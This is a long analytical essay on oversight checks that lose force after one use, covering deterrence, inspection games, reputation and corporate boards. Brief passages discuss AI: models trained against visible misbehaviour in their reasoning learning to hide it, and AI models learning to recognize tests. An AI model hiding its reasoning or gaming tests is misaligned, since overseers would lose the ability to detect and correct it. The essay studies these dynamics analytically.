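# Oversight that can be used only once: how checks lose force in repeated dealings with the party they oversee

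## The problem, and the game theory needed to state it

In oversight, one party, the overseer, may watch another party's conduct and intervene in it. A company's board oversees its chief executive, a constitutional court oversees a government, and a developer oversees the AI system it has trained. A check is a specific power to intervene, such as dismissal, annulment of a law, inspection or shutdown. Some checks are formally strong but can be used only once, because the overseen party then removes the overseer or learns to get around the check.

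In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. Four days later the board agreed to his return, and most of the directors who had decided to dismiss him later left the board, according to the business magazine 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026). The board kept its legal power to dismiss a chief executive but lost most of the directors who had shown they would use it.

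The other case concerns AI models that write out their reasoning before they answer. A developer can read that reasoning for signs of misbehaviour and train the model against any it finds. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), models under direct pressure not to have "bad thoughts" could learn to hide their thinking and keep misbehaving. A developer who corrects a model this way may lose the ability to detect misbehaviour by reading its reasoning.

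A power that can be used only once may still be worth something, because a threat can change conduct without being carried out. "Single-use check" describes such a power but is not an established term. The relevant results come from repeated-game theory, political economy, corporate governance and research on correctable AI, and most come from work on other problems.

### Threats, and what makes them believable

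Game theory studies situations in which the result of one party's action depends on what others do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines a game as consisting of players, the strategies open to each, and payoffs, which are numbers expressing how each player values each outcome. A strategy is a complete plan that covers every situation in which the player might have to choose. A set of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if no player could do better by changing only their own strategy.

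Suppose a board and a chief executive deal with each other only once. If the executive follows the rules, both get 0. If the executive breaks a rule, the board can let it pass, which gives the executive 2 and the board −1, or dismiss the executive, which gives the executive −5 and the board −3 because dismissal is disruptive. The board announces that it will dismiss an executive who breaks any rule. An executive who believes this complies, since 0 is better than −5, and the board loses nothing by keeping its plan because it never has to carry it out. Neither side can gain by changing strategy alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium.

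The threat is also a bluff, because once the executive has broken the rule, the board will let the matter pass, for a payoff of −1, rather than carry out the threat, for −3. Mäler's *Award ceremony speech*, which presented the 1994 economics prize to Reinhard Selten and two others, described such threats as empty because the player who makes them has no interest in carrying them out when the time comes. Selten's remedy was to require that the strategies in an equilibrium be best replies to each other from every point the game could reach, including points the players never expect to reach. Game theorists call this requirement subgame perfection, and they call a threat that meets it credible.

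In a game with a last move, we can find such an equilibrium by backward induction. We work out the final decision first, then use that answer to work out the one before it, and so on back to the start. Here the board would let the violation pass, so the executive, foreseeing this, breaks the rule and gets a payoff of 2. If dismissal left the board with −0.5 instead of −3, the executive would comply, even though the executive's own payoffs are the same in both versions and only the board's payoff from dismissal differs.

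A board that expects more executives, or more years with this one, has a reputation to protect, but a story by Selten casts doubt on whether that makes its bluff credible. A chain store has branches in 20 towns, and in each town in turn a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. A price war would ruin the rival's venture, but in any single town it costs the chain more than sharing the market does. In the twentieth town the chain has no later rivals to deter, so it shares. The nineteenth rival knows that a price war cannot affect what happens in the twentieth town, so the chain shares in the nineteenth too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first. Selten called this a paradox because fighting the first few entrants seems sensible.

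The argument works only if the players know which period is the last. If the dealings may always continue, there is no final town to reason back from, so the players compare streams of payoffs instead. They do this with a discount factor, δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1 that gives the present value of one unit received next period. Magazinnik's MIT lecture slides, *Repeated Games*, list impatience, inflation and the chance that the game ends among the reasons to discount. A payoff of π in every period, starting now, is worth π/(1 − δ), so with δ = 0.9, one unit per period forever is worth 10.

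Her trade example shows that the threat of losing future trade restrains a country only to the extent that it values the future, which the discount factor δ measures. Two countries each earn 10 per period under free trade. A country that imposes tariffs alone earns 12 that period, and if both impose them, each earns 4. If each country would answer a single breach with permanent tariffs, staying open is worth 10/(1 − δ) and a breach is worth 12 + 4δ/(1 − δ). Staying open is therefore at least as good whenever δ is 1/4 or more.

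Subgame perfection can be required in games without a fixed end, although backward induction cannot be used there because there is no final stage from which to start. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy holds, for that reason, that subgame perfection does not apply to such games. But Magazinnik explains that with a discount factor below one, it is enough to check that no player, at any point, would gain by departing from the strategy once and then returning to it.

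### A check that never wears out

The simplest model of oversight has a fully reusable check. In each period the overseen party either complies, for a payoff of 0, or violates, for a gain of g. The overseer detects a violation with probability p, and a detected violator loses L. Both parties face the same situation in the next period, whatever happened in this one.

Write V for what the overseen party expects from next period onward. Complying today is worth 0 + δV. Violating today is worth g − pL + δV. The term δV stands on both sides and cancels, so the party complies when

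pL ≥ g,

taking a tie as compliance. Let the gain be 10 and the loss 50. If the overseer catches three violations in ten, the expected loss is 15, a violation is worth −5 on average, and the party complies. If the overseer catches only one in ten, the expected loss is 5 and each violation brings in 5. The party then violates in every period, which with δ = 0.9 is worth 50 in all. The break-even detection rate is g/L, here one in five. Patience makes no difference to the choice, since it scales the total without changing its sign. Modica (2025), in lecture notes on repeated games, gives the general reason: if the other players' future conduct does not depend on what a player does today, the best reply today is simply the best reply in the one-off game.

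This way of thinking about violations goes back to the economist Gary Becker. In his *Crime and Punishment* (1968), a risk-neutral offender, meaning one who cares only about the average result, responds to the probability of being caught multiplied by the penalty. Catching 3% of violations with a penalty of 500 each deters as well as catching 30% with a penalty of 50, and it requires less spending on police. The calculation leaves out anything the punished party might do to the enforcer afterwards.

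The same inequality appears in work on training language models. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models a "solver" that produces answers and an "auditor" that may check them. Training favours aligned answers when the audit probability, multiplied by the gap between the rewards for aligned and misaligned verdicts, exceeds what the solver gains from misaligning. An "incentive" here is a training signal that makes a behaviour more probable, whether or not the model reasons about rewards. The term needs to be read this way whenever pL ≥ g is applied to an AI system.

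In practice, p depends on how an overseer allocates limited effort. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through an example in which an auditor inspects 8 of a firm's 20 controls each year and spots a deficiency in an inspected control 80% of the time. The chance of catching a given deficiency is 0.8 × 8/20, or 0.32, in one audit and rises to 0.686 over three annual audits. This rise assumes that the auditor returns each year with the same access.

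The political scientist George Tsebelis raised a serious objection to treating p as a fixed number, which *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) restates. The inspector is also a player, and will not keep making inspections that find nothing. Suppose an inspection lowers the inspector's payoff by 2 and catching a violator raises it by 8. Neither side can then settle on one action, because constant inspection would deter the violations that make inspecting worthwhile, and without inspection the violations would return. In equilibrium both randomize. The overseen party violates a quarter of the time (2/8), the rate at which inspection just breaks even, and the inspector inspects at the rate g/L, which is a fifth with the numbers above. Doubling the penalty to 100 halves the inspection rate but leaves the violation rate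 at a quarter.

Ishikawa and Fontanari then dispute how far this holds outside equilibrium. In their simulations of finite populations, whose members copy more successful peers, high penalties did suppress crime. A result about commitment matters more for the baseline game. von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, studies an inspector who has a limited number of visits to spread over a longer period. If the inspector can commit in advance to a random schedule, the inspected party acts legally for as long as visits remain. Without that commitment, both sides randomize. A fixed p therefore describes an overseer bound to a schedule, for instance by statute, and overstates the deterrent effect of one who decides each day whether inspecting is worthwhile.

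### What an unused check proves

When pL is at least g, the overseen party never violates and the overseer never has anything to punish. The baseline check can work perfectly for a century without a single use. So, to all appearances, can a check that does not work at all. With a gain of 10 and a loss of 50, the record looks like this:

| Chance that a violation meets the penalty | Conduct | How often the overseer uses the check |
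|---|---|---|
| 0 | violates every period | never |
| 0.10 | violates every period | one period in ten |
| 0.19 | violates every period | about one period in five |
| 0.30 | complies every period | never |

A stronger check is used more, until it is strong enough to deter, and then it is not used at all. We therefore can't distinguish the top row from the bottom row by counting interventions.

In March 1788, Alexander Hamilton defended the American president's proposed veto in *The Federalist 73* and gave two reasons why a veto might go unused. The first was deterrence, since legislators who expect opposition often hold back from what they would otherwise rush into. The second was reluctance. Hamilton observed that no British king had refused a bill for a very long time, and argued that a king would use all his influence to stop an unwelcome bill before it reached him, so that he would not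 have to either accept it or defy the nation. He expected presidents to use their weaker veto, which two thirds of each house can override, more readily, and thought that it might be more effective for that reason. The British veto never came back into use. UK Parliament's *Royal Assent* dates the last refusal to 1708 and describes assent today as a formality. By 1788 there had been no refusals for eighty years, but nobody could have told from that record alone whether the power was deterring Parliament, working through private pressure, or no longer had any force.

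A check that works may rarely be used, so the way to judge its force is to look at the conduct of the overseen party. *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* (Weingast and Moran, 1982) tried this with the US Federal Trade Commission. It argued that rare congressional hearings, which critics had taken as proof that agencies ran themselves, fit full congressional control just as well, because the better the threat of sanctions (the "club behind the door") works, the less often Congress has to carry it out. The paper compared the commission's choice of cases between 1964 and 1976 with the ratings that a liberal advocacy group, Americans for Democratic Action, gave to the senators on its oversight subcommittee. When the subcommittee was more liberal, the commission brought a larger share of its cases under the consumer-credit law that liberal senators favoured.

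That is decent evidence that the commission was not out of Congress's control. It is weaker evidence that fear of punishment made the commission comply, since Congress also influenced its budget and appointments, and the chairman who took over in 1977 had been chief of staff of the parent Senate committee. Congress did punish the commission in 1979, when the Senate held hearings and Congress began to halt the commission's most disputed work. By then almost the whole subcommittee had changed, and its average rating had fallen from 57 to 26 in two years. According to Weingast and Moran, that was faster than an agency with many cases under way could adjust.

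Congress could hold those hearings and still have the power to hold more. The baseline game assumes the same of every overseer's check, which works equally well next period whether or not it is used now. A single-use check breaks this one assumption. A violation that draws the penalty today then changes what the overseen party can get away with tomorrow, so the term δV no longer cancels and pL ≥ g is no longer the right test.

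## What makes a check single-use

Two probabilities measure how much a check loses through use. The survival probability, s, is the chance that it still works next period if the overseer uses it now. Persistence, q, is the chance that it still works next period if the overseer holds it back. Axelrod and Iliev (2014) introduced both in *Timing of cyber conflict* to study when a state should exploit a secret flaw in a rival's computers. An attack may lead the rival to find and repair the flaw, but the rival may also find it without any attack.

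A check is single-use when s is low, q is clearly higher, and the difference comes from how the overseen party responds to the use or what it learns from it. This is a matter of degree, from s = 0 for a strictly single-use check to s = 1 in the baseline game. For values in between, if s stays the same after every use and the check loses nothing while idle, an overseer can expect 1/(1 − s) uses from it, which is ten when s is 0.9, two when s is 0.5, and about 1.1 when s is 0.1.

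We can roughly estimate s and q for software flaws from figures given by Axelrod and Iliev. Attacks through flaws that the software's makers don't know about last 312 days on average. If discovery is equally likely every day, about 31% of these attacks last a full year, so s is near 0.3. But over three years, other people independently found only 3–5% of the hundreds of flaws discovered in the Chrome and Firefox browsers. An unused flaw therefore has a 98 or 99% chance of lasting a year, so q is near 1.

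The same flaw has a lower s against a vigilant target than against a careless one. In oversight, s also depends on who is being overseen. An inspectorate may be able to fine small firms every year, yet lose its funding the first time it fines the ministry that pays for it. The cyber model can describe how a check survives, but not how it deters. A secret flaw is useful only while the target doesn't know about it, whereas a board's power to dismiss an executive deters only if the executive knows about it.

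### How use destroys a check

The most direct way for the overseen party, or someone on its side, to destroy a check is to remove the overseer or take away something the overseer needs. For example, managers might replace an auditor who objected to their accounts.

An overseer can lose the power to have misconduct punished even if the formal arrangements stay in place. In Udaipur, India, a non-governmental organization recorded whether government nurses were present at their clinics, and the government began to punish the worst absentees. Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster (2016), in *Putting a Band-Aid on a corpse*, report that the monitoring was extremely effective at first. After a few months, the local health administration apparently began letting nurses claim more and more "exempt days", and eighteen months after the start the scheme had no effect. The monitors could still count absences,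 but an absence no longer led to a penalty. J-PAL's *Incentives for Nurses in the Public Health Care System in Udaipur, India*, a summary by a poverty-research centre, concludes that such schemes quickly fail if supervisors have any discretion over applying them. This check was not strictly single-use, since it worked repeatedly before it failed. But even a check with a 90% chance of surviving each month has only a 15% chance of lasting eighteen months.

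Other checks depend on a secret, and using them can give it away. A tax authority that quotes a figure from a hidden ledger lets the firm know that someone has copied the ledger. The check is lost when the other side works this out, which may be long after the check was used. Stuxnet, a computer worm that disabled about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant, went undetected for 17 months, according to Axelrod and Iliev. Its designers had built it to hide the machines' changes in speed from the plant's control panel.

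A check can also lose force while the overseer keeps its post, its powers and its secrets, because the overseen party learns to misbehave in ways the check does not catch. *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) documents this in Chilean street markets. Chile bans the sale of hake every September, when the fish reproduces. In the trial, government inspectors visited randomly chosen groups of markets and fined illegal sellers $200, about two weeks' earnings, while trained shoppers tried to buy hake at the stalls. Enforcement alone cut the share of stalls openly selling fresh hake by about 18 percentage points. But some vendors hid the fish in coolers, or put it on ice and claimed it was from August. When those sales are counted too, the estimated fall is 13 points, which is too imprecise to rule out no effect.

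In their model, after each inspection the vendor expects more inspections, which deters selling, but also learns how to avoid a fine, which makes selling more attractive. This learning can undo the deterrence in the earlier example, where an expected loss of 15 deterred a violation worth 10. If the violator learns to escape half of the penalties by taking precautions that cost 1, the total expected cost falls to 8.5, which is less than the violation is worth.

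Inspections on unpredictable days reduced sales by 19 points, compared with 6 points for inspections on a fixed schedule, and the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Infrequent inspections also seemed to work better than frequent ones, as we would expect if vendors learn from each one, but that difference could easily be chance. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak also had not specified their tests of learning in advance. The trial is therefore good evidence that vendors adapted to enforcement, but weaker evidence that more inspections made them better at adapting. Tests that an AI model learns to recognize may lose force in a similar way.

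### Checks that only look single-use

A check that leaves the overseer worse off each time can still be used again. The board that lost 3 by dismissing one executive can dismiss the next and lose another 3. A check can also lose force with use even when it is free. In *Deterring fraud by looking away*, Okat (2016) analyses audits in which people learn the weaknesses of any method they face many times. The auditor deters fraud better by switching methods at random and, in the extreme, gains by refusing to audit, even though audits are free.

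An overseer may also give up on a check after one attempt because it failed. If a fine was always too small to matter, it will be just as small the second time, so using it did not weaken it. A power that lapses on a fixed date disappears whether or not anyone uses it, so s and q fall together.

A dismissal may happen only once because it succeeded. The executive is gone, and the board can still dismiss the successor. The future term δV does not cancel in this case either, but here that helps the overseer, because a violator who loses the post also loses its future value. In the earlier example, a penalty of 50, imposed on one violation in ten, was too weak to deter a gain of 10. If the executive would also lose a job whose remaining years are worth 60 today, the expected loss rises from 5 to 11, and the executive complies.

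### An inspector with one visit

A limit on the number of inspections can make a check scarce even if the overseen party neither retaliates nor learns from it. If a treaty allows one inspection a year, an inspector who has used it has none left until the next year. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, studied an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as seismic events that could be secret nuclear tests. Game theorists call such models inspection games. In von Stengel's recursive version, the players face the same game again after each period, with fewer periods and perhaps fewer inspections left.

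The smallest interesting case has two periods and one inspection. The inspected party can violate at most once and can see whether the inspector has already visited. A visit always catches a violation in the same period. The inspector gets 1 for catching a violation, −1 for missing one and 0 if there is none, and the inspected party gets the opposite.

We start with the second period. If the inspector has already made the visit, the inspected party can violate safely, and the inspector gets −1. If the inspector still has the visit, it will cover the second period, so the party complies and the inspector gets 0. Putting these results into the first period gives the inspector's payoffs:

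| First period | Party complies | Party violates |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector visits | −1 | 1 |
| Inspector waits | 0 | −1 |

The inspector loses 1 under any fixed plan that the party can predict, because the party violates in whichever of the two periods it doesn't expect a visit.

Now suppose the inspector visits in the first period with probability x. If the party complies then, the inspector's average payoff is −x. If the party violates, it is x − (1 − x), or 2x − 1. The inspector can guarantee only the lower of these payoffs, which is highest when the two are equal. Setting −x = 2x − 1 gives x = 1/3, so the expected loss is 1/3 instead of 1. By the same method, the inspected party violates in the first period with probability 1/3.

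Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, added the assumption that an inspector can announce a random schedule in advance, while a party that has promised to comply can't openly threaten to break its word. In the two-period case, if the inspector must stick to the one-third lottery, the party violates only when the visit falls in the first period, which leaves the second unguarded.

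A bigger budget relieves this kind of scarcity. With the same payoffs and one intended violation over ten periods, the inspector's expected loss under von Stengel's formula falls from 0.82 with one inspection to 0.20 with five.

An inspector with a single visit may do best to use it early. The usual reason for saving it is that early use gives the opponent "free rein afterward", but Ferguson and Melolidakis give a counterexample in *On the Inspection Game*. A firm has twenty truckloads of toxic waste and can dump one in the river each day for twenty days. Dumping a load costs the firm 1 if the inspector is watching and nothing otherwise, while legal disposal costs 0.5. The inspector can watch on only one day. The best plan is to watch each day with probability 1/2 until the visit is used. With any lower probability, dumping would cost less on average than legal disposal. On average the inspector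 uses the visit on about the second day, and the firm can then dump the rest freely.

Randomizing helps in these games because a visit that coincides with a violation leads to a penalty. Retaliation can prevent the penalty. Suppose the inspected party in the two-period game, once caught, can expel the inspector before any penalty takes effect, so that a caught violation does as much harm as a missed one. The 1 in the table then becomes −1. If the party violates in the first period, the inspector gets −1 whatever the outcome of the lottery, so no value of x helps. The result in von Stengel does not cover this case because it assumes that the inspector always prefers catching a violation to missing it.

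If the retaliation comes only after the penalty has taken effect, a lottery can hide when the one use will come but can't raise s, because an executive doesn't need to predict a dismissal to punish the directors who voted for it. Unpredictability is more useful against adaptation, as the Chilean trial suggests, because vendors have to learn a pattern before they can exploit it.

### What exactly is lost

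The definition does not specify what it means for a check to "work" after use. An overseer needs people willing to act, the legal power to act, and information about when to act. To deter the overseen party, it also needs that party to believe it will act. Losing any one of these can disable a check, even if the others remain.

For example, an employee secretly tells a regulator about falsified safety records, and the regulator acts on a detail that only three people knew, so the firm works out who talked. The regulator keeps its staff and its powers, and firms may believe more strongly than before that it will act, but it has lost its source inside this firm. Its ability to act on this informant's reports was single-use, but its general power to punish firms was not. If three hundred people had known the detail, s would have been much higher. Axelrod and Iliev compare a secret software flaw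 to a double agent, whom the enemy may discover while the handlers are still waiting for an important occasion to use him. An informant can also be discovered before the regulator acts on any report, so q is below 1 too.

Under the definition used here, resignation is closer to a budget of one than to a single-use check. A finance director who resigns over misleading accounts can't do so again, so s is 0, but she lost her post through her own act, not through anything the chief executive did or learned. The distinction makes little difference to deciding when to resign, but it matters for remedies, because protecting directors from retaliation can't give her a second resignation. If she only threatens to resign, and stays when the company ignores her, she keeps her post and her right to leave, but the chief executive no longer believes she will use that right.

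A failed vote to remove a chief executive can weaken the board's check by revealing how many directors support removal. Suppose that removal takes five votes out of nine and only four directors vote for it. Everyone stays in their post and the board's legal power is unchanged, but the executive now knows who the four are and that they fell short. If the executive already knew this, the check was already weak and the vote did not weaken it further. But if the executive had been complying for fear of a majority that did not exist, the vote removed a real deterrent, even though the board could never have carried out the threat. A close vote could also strengthen the check by showing the executive that one more director would be enough.

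The hardest case to judge from formal rules is a new overseer with the same legal power as the old one, such as OpenAI's board after most of the directors behind the 2023 dismissal had left. Whether the check has survived depends on what the new directors would do given the same facts. If the overseen party chose them because they were unlikely to act, s is near 0, even though their legal power is unchanged. If someone independent appointed them and they would make the same decision, the check has survived, though the executive may not believe that until the new directors have had a chance to show it.

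## Why a check that works once deters less

A single-use check needs a heavier penalty than the baseline condition pL ≥ g requires, because a party that has been punished once may be free of the check afterwards.

### Punishment also buys freedom

The following calculation is an illustration based on the baseline game and does not come from the literature. It keeps the gain g, the detection rate p and the loss L, but the check now survives each use with probability s. Once the check is gone, the party gains g in every later period without risk. The overseer punishes every violation it detects, and an unused check never lapses, so q is 1.

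If freedom from the check brings a gain of g in every period, starting with the next one, it is worth δg/(1 − δ) today, where δ is the discount factor. With δ = 0.9, that is nine times g.

Complying in every period is worth 0. Now suppose the party violates once and then complies for as long as the check works. It gains g at once, expects to lose pL, and has some chance of winning its freedom. For that to happen, the overseer must detect the violation (probability p) and the check must then fail (probability 1 − s). The violation is therefore worth

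g − pL + p(1 − s) × δg/(1 − δ).

The party complies when this total is zero or less, which gives the new condition:

pL ≥ g[1 + p(1 − s)δ/(1 − δ)].

When s = 1, the second term in the brackets disappears and the expression reduces to the baseline. The table gives the smallest penalty that deters a violation worth 1 when detection is certain.

| Survival probability | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.99 |
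|---|---|---|---|
| s = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| s = 0.5 | 1.5 | 5.5 | 50.5 |
| s = 0 | 2 | 10 | 100 |

Patience weakens deterrence here, although it made no difference in the baseline game and helped in the trade example. A patient party places more value on the freedom that follows punishment, so the overseer needs a heavier penalty to deter it.

Better detection reduces only part of the penalty needed to deter violations. Dividing the condition by p gives L ≥ g/p + (1 − s)δg/(1 − δ), and the last term does not contain p. In the earlier example, with a gain of 10, a loss of 50 and three in ten violations detected, a reusable check deterred violations comfortably. With δ = 0.9, the same check stops deterring them once s drops below about 0.81. If the check is strictly single-use (s = 0), the required penalty is 100 even when the overseer catches every violation.

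A single-use check also changes Becker's trade-off between detection and severity. In the baseline game, a penalty of 500 at 3% detection deters as well as a penalty of 50 at 30%. With a strictly single-use check and a gain of 10, the penalty of 500 still deters, because about 423 is enough, but the penalty of 50 falls well short of the 123 needed. Lower detection helps here because catching a violator uses up the check and leaves them free to violate afterwards.

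If L is smaller than the value of that freedom, the party wants the overseer to punish it. A penalty of 50 that brings freedom worth 90 leaves the party 40 better off, before counting whatever it gained from the violation. Such a party would benefit from committing a trivial but conspicuous offence just to make the overseer use the check. In *The Art of Commitment*, the economist Thomas Schelling gives a domestic example of a threat that has already been used. He sometimes warned his children vaguely that bad behaviour would make him angry, and the warning would begin to impress one child until another pointed out that "Daddy's mad already."

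The condition overstates the problem when the check may lapse even if it is never used. If the check's persistence q is below 1, the term (1 − s)δ/(1 − δ) becomes (q − s)δ/(1 − qδ). With q = 0.9 and s = 0, the required penalty in the middle column of the table falls from 10 to about 5.3, because the party can expect some freedom from the check without being punished.

### Why small violations go unanswered

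An overseer with a fragile check has a reason not to punish every violation it detects. Suppose each violation does 10 of harm, and the check prevents one violation per period for as long as it deters. With δ = 0.9, deterrence from next period onward is worth 90. The party now violates, and by acting the overseer could prevent today's harm of 10. How acting affects later deterrence, compared with doing nothing, depends on s and on what the party would infer from inaction:

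| | Party takes inaction for patience and complies again | Party takes inaction for weakness and violates from then on |
|---|---|---|
| Reusable check (s = 1) | no difference | acting saves 90 |
| Strictly single-use check (s = 0) | acting sacrifices 90 | no difference |

In the lower left cell the overseer should overlook the violation, since preventing a harm of 10 would cost 90. But a party that can work this out will violate again next period. The overseer will then have the same reason to overlook that violation, so the check it saved never deters the party. In the lower right cell the overseer has nothing left to save, so it should act if today's harm exceeds the direct cost of acting. Concern for the future gives the overseer a reason to act only in the upper right cell, and a strictly single-use check can never be in that cell.

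The party may also conclude from inaction that the overseer tolerates violations up to a certain size. It can then repeatedly commit violations just under that size. This is usually called salami tactics. *Salami Tactics* (Maass, 2021) traces the name to the late 1940s, when the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi claimed to have beaten his rivals by getting them to abandon ever larger parts of their own party, like slices of salami.

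Schelling thought a child must have invented the method of testing a threat in small steps. A child told not to go in the water sits on the bank with bare feet submerged, then stands up, then wades, then goes a little deeper, and before long the parent is calling out not to swim out of sight. Schelling explained that nobody can define a commitment in every detail, so each one has a threshold below which it is "just not operative", and that threshold is usually unclear. The intruder tests it with a step that could pass for an accident. If the other side objects, the intruder apologizes, and if not, the step becomes a precedent for a slightly larger one. The lecture notes *Credible Commitments* apply this to Cold War Berlin. Soviet troops arrive to keep things calm after border clashes, then cut the road to West Berlin as an exercise of sovereignty, and East Germany then offers to supply the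 city. No single move is plainly the invasion that the Western threat was meant to deter.

The losses from small violations can add up to more than the violation that the overseer meant to prevent. If the overseer acts only against violations worth 5 or more, a party that takes 4 every period collects gains worth 40 today, four times the value of one full violation. The overseer could instead keep a running total and act when it reaches 5. That works if everyone agrees on what counts towards the total, but the party disputes this. And by the time the total reaches 5, most of the harm has already happened, and the check can prevent only the latest violation.

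According to Maass, one condition that makes salami tactics attractive to an expanding state is that retaliation would harm the side that retaliates. Maass writes about territory and war, but a single-use check seems to meet this condition in almost any setting, because an overseer that uses it, even with good reason, may lose all its later deterrence.

Schelling's remedy was a reputation for being "occasionally unreasonable". A country that sometimes reacts when it doesn't need to makes loopholes less attractive, just as a few randomly placed booby traps can substitute for a reliable tripwire. This suits a country that can set another trap after the first goes off. An overseer with only one trap may lose it to a trivial violation, leaving the party free to commit serious ones. If the penalty is 50 and the freedom that follows is worth 90, the party would set off the trap deliberately.

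### Building a reputation with one use

Leaving a reusable check unused can hurt an overseer only if the party it oversees learns something from the inaction. In Selten's chain-store game, the rivals learn nothing, because they can work out from the start that the chain will always share the market. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, point out that even a rival who had watched the chain fight every previous entrant would expect it to share the next market. They see this irrelevance of past behaviour as the heart of the paradox, and they attribute it to the assumption that everyone knows the chain's motives, knows that everyone else knows them, and so on.

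The result changes if rivals have even a little doubt about whether the chain would lose by fighting. In *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, Kreps and Wilson (1982) let the rivals suspect that the chain may be "strong", meaning that it gains from a price war. In their main numerical example, a rival gets 0 by staying out, 1/2 if it enters and the chain shares the market, and −1/2 if it enters and the chain fights. The rival therefore enters only if it thinks the chain is more likely to share than to fight. An ordinary, "weak" chain loses 1 by fighting, but it fights early entrants anyway because sharing even once would prove that it is weak, and every later rival would then enter.

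With n towns left, a rival stays out if the chance that the chain is strong exceeds (1/2)ⁿ. With ten towns left, this threshold is about one in a thousand. If the rivals in Selten's twenty towns put the chance at one in ten, the first seventeen stay out and the eighteenth enters. A weak chain then fights with probability 1/3. If the chain fights, the next rival raises its estimate that the chain is strong from 1/10 to 1/4. Later rivals learn nothing from a town where nobody enters, so the chain's reputation doesn't change.

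Milgrom and Roberts reach a similar result in a model where rivals have a different doubt. The rivals suspect that the chain may be following a fixed rule, such as always fighting. Milgrom and Roberts also find that a reputation is worth more, and justifies a greater cost to build, the more often its owner can use it. In Kreps and Wilson's model, too, the outcome depends on how many occasions the chain has left to show that it is tough. Both papers assume that a chain that has fought one price war can fight the next.

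Suppose instead that the chain can fight only once. This extends their model and is not a result they prove. A weak chain that fights loses 1 and cannot deter later rivals by threatening to fight again, so it never fights. Rivals therefore stay out only if they think the chance that the chain is strong is at least 1/2. This threshold is the same however many towns remain, whereas a chance of one in a thousand was enough with ten towns to go when the chain could fight repeatedly.

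Even a strong chain might share the market if it can fight only once. Kreps and Wilson describe an equilibrium with two towns in which the first rival enters and the chain shares the market whether it is strong or weak. The second rival stays out if the chain shared and enters if it fought. Kreps and Wilson reject this equilibrium as not very sensible, because the second rival would have to treat a fight as evidence of weakness. But if the chain can fight only once, the second rival's behaviour makes sense, because a chain that shared the first market can still fight and one that fought cannot.

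When s is between 0 and 1, deterrence depends largely on whether later rivals can see that the check has survived. If they can't, the next rival will expect another fight with a probability of at most s, even after a fight that convinced everyone the chain was tough, so deterrence needs an s above 1/2. If they can see it, a much lower s may be enough. Suppose a town with no entry is worth 2 to the chain, δ is 0.9, and a surviving check deters every later rival. Successful deterrence is then worth 18 from the next town on, so a fight that costs 1 pays off if s is above 1/18. A long future can therefore make a fragile check worth using, as long as each challenger is a different firm.

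Most overseers face the same party repeatedly. Kreps and Wilson found that replacing the many rivals in their basic model with a single persistent one made no difference. It does make a difference when the check is fragile, because the rival that provokes a price war is still there to benefit if the check fails. A rival will accept a loss of 1/2 in a price war if it then has a good chance of entering unopposed and gaining 1/2 each time.

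The outcome changes again when the chain is also unsure about the rival. In that version of Kreps and Wilson's game, both sides have a reputation to protect, and each may keep fighting at a loss, hoping that the other will give in first. A government that repeatedly defies a court may be playing such a game, but the court cannot keep playing if the government suspends the court after it annuls one law.

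An overseer's willingness to act can also become known through, for example, press reports or the way directors vote on other matters. *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals* (Dilmé and Kolb, 2026) adds such news to the chain-store game by giving the rivals a noisy public signal, after each town, of whether the chain is tough or normal. The news tends to wear away any reputation that a normal chain builds. The paper shows that near-complete deterrence in a long game then requires the cost of fighting to stay below a certain limit. If the signals are informative enough, a sufficiently costly fight rules out full deterrence even for an extremely patient chain. The chain can still repair some of the damage by fighting again, but an overseer with a strictly single-use check could do so only by using up the check.

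### When the argument does not apply

The new compliance condition assumes that the party survives the penalty and can then benefit from acting unchecked. If the penalty always removes the party, the extra term disappears and pL ≥ g is enough. If removal works half the time, the extra term is halved, and in the example with δ = 0.9 a strictly single-use check needs a penalty of 5.5 instead of 10. But removal often fails for the same reason that the check does. The allies who reinstate a dismissed executive may also force out the directors who dismissed him, so he also escapes much of the penalty L. If retaliation cancels the whole penalty, increasing its nominal size does not make it deter.

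A fragile check deters less only if the party believes that it is fragile. Tyler (2025), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, describes rule-following as a response to the perceived likelihood of detection and punishment, and notes that experiencing a sanction changes people's estimates of future ones. The s in the condition is therefore the party's own estimate of the check's chance of surviving. In the example with δ = 0.9, a penalty of 6 deters anyone who thinks that chance is at least 44%, even if it is actually zero. The overseer can benefit from this mistake until the first use exposes it. But a party that wrongly thinks a durable check is fragile may violate the rules to get rid of it.

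Even a party that knows the true s may not look far enough ahead for s to affect its decision. In *When Brute Force Fails*, a report on crime control for the US Department of Justice, Kleiman (2005) argues that many offenders are reckless, impulsive and short-sighted. For a party with δ = 0.1, a strictly single-use check needs a penalty of only 1.11, compared with 1 for a reusable check. The argument therefore applies most strongly to patient parties that plan ahead, such as governments and large firms.

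It also assumes that nobody replaces the overseer or restores its power. If there is a 50% chance each period, starting with the next, that someone restores a working check, the party can expect only a short period of freedom, and the required penalty falls from 10 to about 1.8. This holds only if the new overseer would actually use the restored check. Voters, courts and investors can sometimes restore one.

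Finally, the argument assumes a single overseen party. An overseer that can punish only a few parties can still restrain many at once if it announces whom it will punish first. The Volokh Conspiracy blog post *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (2009) explains this idea, which comes from Mark Kleiman and Beau Kilmer's paper *The Dynamics of Deterrence*. Al and Bob each face a rule that costs $10 to obey. The penalty for breaking it is $15, but the enforcer can punish only one person per round. If both break the rule and the enforcer picks one at random, each expects to lose $7.50. That is less than the cost of obeying, so both break it.

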